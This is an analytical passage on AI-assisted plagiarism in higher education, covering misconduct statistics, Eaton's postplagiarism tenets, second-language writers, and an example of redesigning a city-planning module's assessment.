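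One explanation is substitution, in which students who would once have copied from a website now use a chatbot. Another is relabelling. More than 27% of the responding universities did not yet record AI misuse separately in 2023–24. Such a university might have 20 plagiarism cases per 1,000 students, five of which involve chatbots. If it starts to record those five separately, its plagiarism rate falls to 15 and its AI rate rises from zero to five, even though students' behaviour has not changed.

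Relabelling plagiarism as AI misconduct would not by itself change their combined rate, which fell from 20.3 per 1,000 in 2023–24 to an estimated 16 in 2024–25. Plagiarism fell by 6.7 and AI misconduct rose by 2.4, so relabelling could explain at most about a third of the fall in plagiarism, if the estimates are right. They are based on figures collected up to May, before the academic year had ended.

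Students switching from copying to AI could explain a falling total if AI use is harder to prove. If every missing plagiarist had switched to a chatbot, the figures would imply that universities caught those students only about a third as often as before. That is plausible, since 94% of the AI-written work that researchers submitted in a test at the University of Reading went undetected. But students may also have copied less for other reasons, such as the return of supervised exams after many assessments moved online during the pandemic.

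Changes in detection also affect both rates. AI cases may have increased because lecturers learned what to look for or because more universities bought detectors. Plagiarism figures may soon be harder to compare with earlier years, because some universities are giving up their usual text-matching service. Times Higher Education's *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their Turnitin contracts. Unless they replace the service with something equally good, recorded plagiarism could fall even if students copy just as much.

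The Guardian's figures are therefore good evidence that universities are handling more AI cases, but poor evidence of how many students commit AIgiarism. More recent evidence also points to a rise. The OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, still receives few complaints about AI, but understands from universities and student representatives that universities are handling more AI misconduct cases themselves. At Imperial, AI cases rose from four in 2023–24 to fourteen in 2024–25. Imperial recorded them all as either an "exam offence" or "dishonest practice", so universities can count AI cases without creating a separate offence, as long as they record the tool as well as the charge.

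### Postplagiarism

Sarah Elaine Eaton, an academic integrity researcher at the University of Calgary, thinks that the older idea of plagiarism no longer fits how people write. Eaton (2023), in *Postplagiarism*, describes an era in which AI is a normal part of learning and communication. It has six tenets:

- Writing by humans and AI together will become normal.
- AI enhances human creativity.
- Language barriers will disappear.
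- People can give up control of their writing to AI, but not responsibility for it.
- Attribution remains important.
- Historical definitions of plagiarism no longer apply.

Eaton considers it futile to look for where the human's work ends and the AI's begins in a shared text. If a student asks for a paragraph, rewrites half of it, and has the chatbot revise the result, it may be impossible to tell who wrote which sentence. The four-part definition of AIgiarism does not require this distinction, since the student can still disclose that AI wrote and revised much of the paragraph. But labelling every sentence would be impractical.

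One criticism of postplagiarism is that it gives up accountability. If nobody can tell which part of an essay is the student's, it seems that nobody can blame the student for claiming too much. Eaton's fourth tenet partly answers this, because under it a student who submits an invented reference remains responsible for it.

However, taking responsibility for a text is different from having done the work. A student can check every claim in a chatbot's essay and accept full responsibility for any errors without being able to write such an essay. Eaton's tenet about attribution helps only if attribution includes saying what the AI did. If it only means crediting human sources, the student could cite them all correctly and still mislead the lecturer.

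The last tenet also goes too far if taken literally. Copying a page from a historian's book without credit is still plagiarism, even if most people now write with AI. Eaton is more convincing on policy, since universities need to adapt definitions that assume every source is a person.

The tenet about language barriers is hardest to apply to students who are learning the language of their course. In *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, Çelik (2026) objects that universities treat AI use as either permitted or cheating, when for second-language writers it is a question of learning. Çelik compares this with the plagiarism policies of the 2000s, which treated copying as a moral failure.

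A student writing in a second language may ask a chatbot to rephrase an awkward sentence, compare the two versions and use the new construction unaided a week later. Another may have it rewrite a whole essay without reading the result. A rule that simply allows or forbids rephrasing treats both students alike, so it does not help the lecturer tell which one is learning. Distinguishing permission from disclosure does not solve this either, since both students could fully disclose what they did.

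The answer matters to such students. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that non-native English speakers at British universities are among those who regularly rely on AI. But Çelik's objection does not justify concealment. A lecturer who does not know that a chatbot rewrote an essay cannot help the student with the English they have not yet learned. A better policy would let these students use AI for language, and ask them to keep their first draft and explain a few of the changes.

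### Changing the assessment

In *Talk Is Cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that rules about AI cannot secure an assessment if lecturers have no way to enforce them. They distinguish between discursive changes, which give students new instructions, and structural changes, which alter the task. A discursive change might be a traffic-light system in which green allows AI, amber allows some uses and red forbids it. The student still completes the same task at home, and the rule works only if they choose to follow it.

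An amber rule might allow AI for ideas but not for writing. The finished essay may look the same whether the student followed the rule or broke it. If it does, neither the essay nor its mark can show that the student can write unaided. Corbin, Dawson and Liu conclude that universities should focus on changing the assessment instead of drawing finer lines between permitted and forbidden uses.

Their argument is strongest for fine distinctions like this one. Some other rules are easier to enforce, such as the Rotterdam programme's requirement to submit a statement of AI use. An unenforceable rule may still be useful. The title of the July 2026 Times Higher Education article indicates that most students deny using AI when it is forbidden. Some are probably lying, but others may follow the rule, though they may then compete with classmates who break it.

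England's regulator, the Office for Students, now also favours redesign. In November 2026 it warned universities that they were too vulnerable to AI cheating and could face fines, according to an iFeng summary of a Financial Times story. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, said detectors were too unreliable for disciplinary use and it was better to design assessments that ruled out cheating. He praised the University of Bath for combining exams in which students cannot use AI with assessments that assume they will. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) describes the underlying concern: AI can produce high-scoring work that does not show whether students have the skills being assessed.

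Phil Newton of Swansea University, writing for the think tank Policy Exchange, found from requests made in 2024 that 78% of British universities set remote online exams but only 10% had online supervision. He wants supervised assessment to become the norm, and universities to tell employers how they assessed each graduate.

### One assignment before and after

Suppose a city planning module assesses its 120 students with an essay on congestion charges. The table shows how the lecturer might redesign it.

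| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work at home | A 2,000-word essay on whether a city should charge drivers, worth 100% | A 1,000-word recommendation for one city, worth 30% |
| Rule on AI at home | Ideas only, no writing | Any use, with a short statement of what AI did |
| Supervised work | None | A 90-minute task without AI, worth 50%, applying the recommendation to a city the student has not studied |
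| Conversation | None | Ten minutes on the choices behind the recommendation, worth 20% |

A student could get full marks on the old version by submitting a chatbot's essay. The new version gives 70% of the mark for explaining the recommendation and deciding whether it suits a city with, say, poorer residents and fewer buses. A student who used a chatbot to learn the subject could do this well, but one who only copied its answer would probably do badly.

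The new version takes more work to run. The conversations alone take 20 hours of examiner time, or 40 if two examiners attend each one. The university also has to find rooms and supervisors for the written task and make arrangements for disabled students. Marking a shorter essay saves some time, but the lecturer has to choose a new city every year.

Teachers and students who have tried other forms of redesign report similar drawbacks. Gəruslu and colleagues rewrote computing courses in Northern Ireland and Azerbaijan so that students knew when to use AI, when to delay it and when to avoid it. Students and teachers reported benefits, but also more mental effort for students and more design work for teachers. The study relied mainly on open-ended questionnaires, so it does not show how much students learned or whether fewer cheated.

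Supervised tasks also don't test some abilities. A student who writes well in 90 minutes may be unable to plan a long argument or find good sources over several weeks. The conversation can also disadvantage anxious students, as oral questioning does in misconduct cases. Peter Scarfe, who worked on the Reading test, told The Guardian that moving every assessment to in-person conditions was unfeasible. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London objected to replacing coursework with more exams because memorised knowledge is becoming less valuable.

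Redesign does not remove the need for rules either. A student who hides a phone during the supervised task still breaks a rule, though one that is easier to enforce. A student who has a chatbot write the recommendation at home and claims to have written it alone still commits AIgiarism, even if the deception now affects only 30% of the mark. For a master's thesis, a university can add regular meetings and an oral examination, but it cannot supervise six months of writing. A journal has even less control, because it normally sees an article only after the authors have finished it and must rely on what they disclose.
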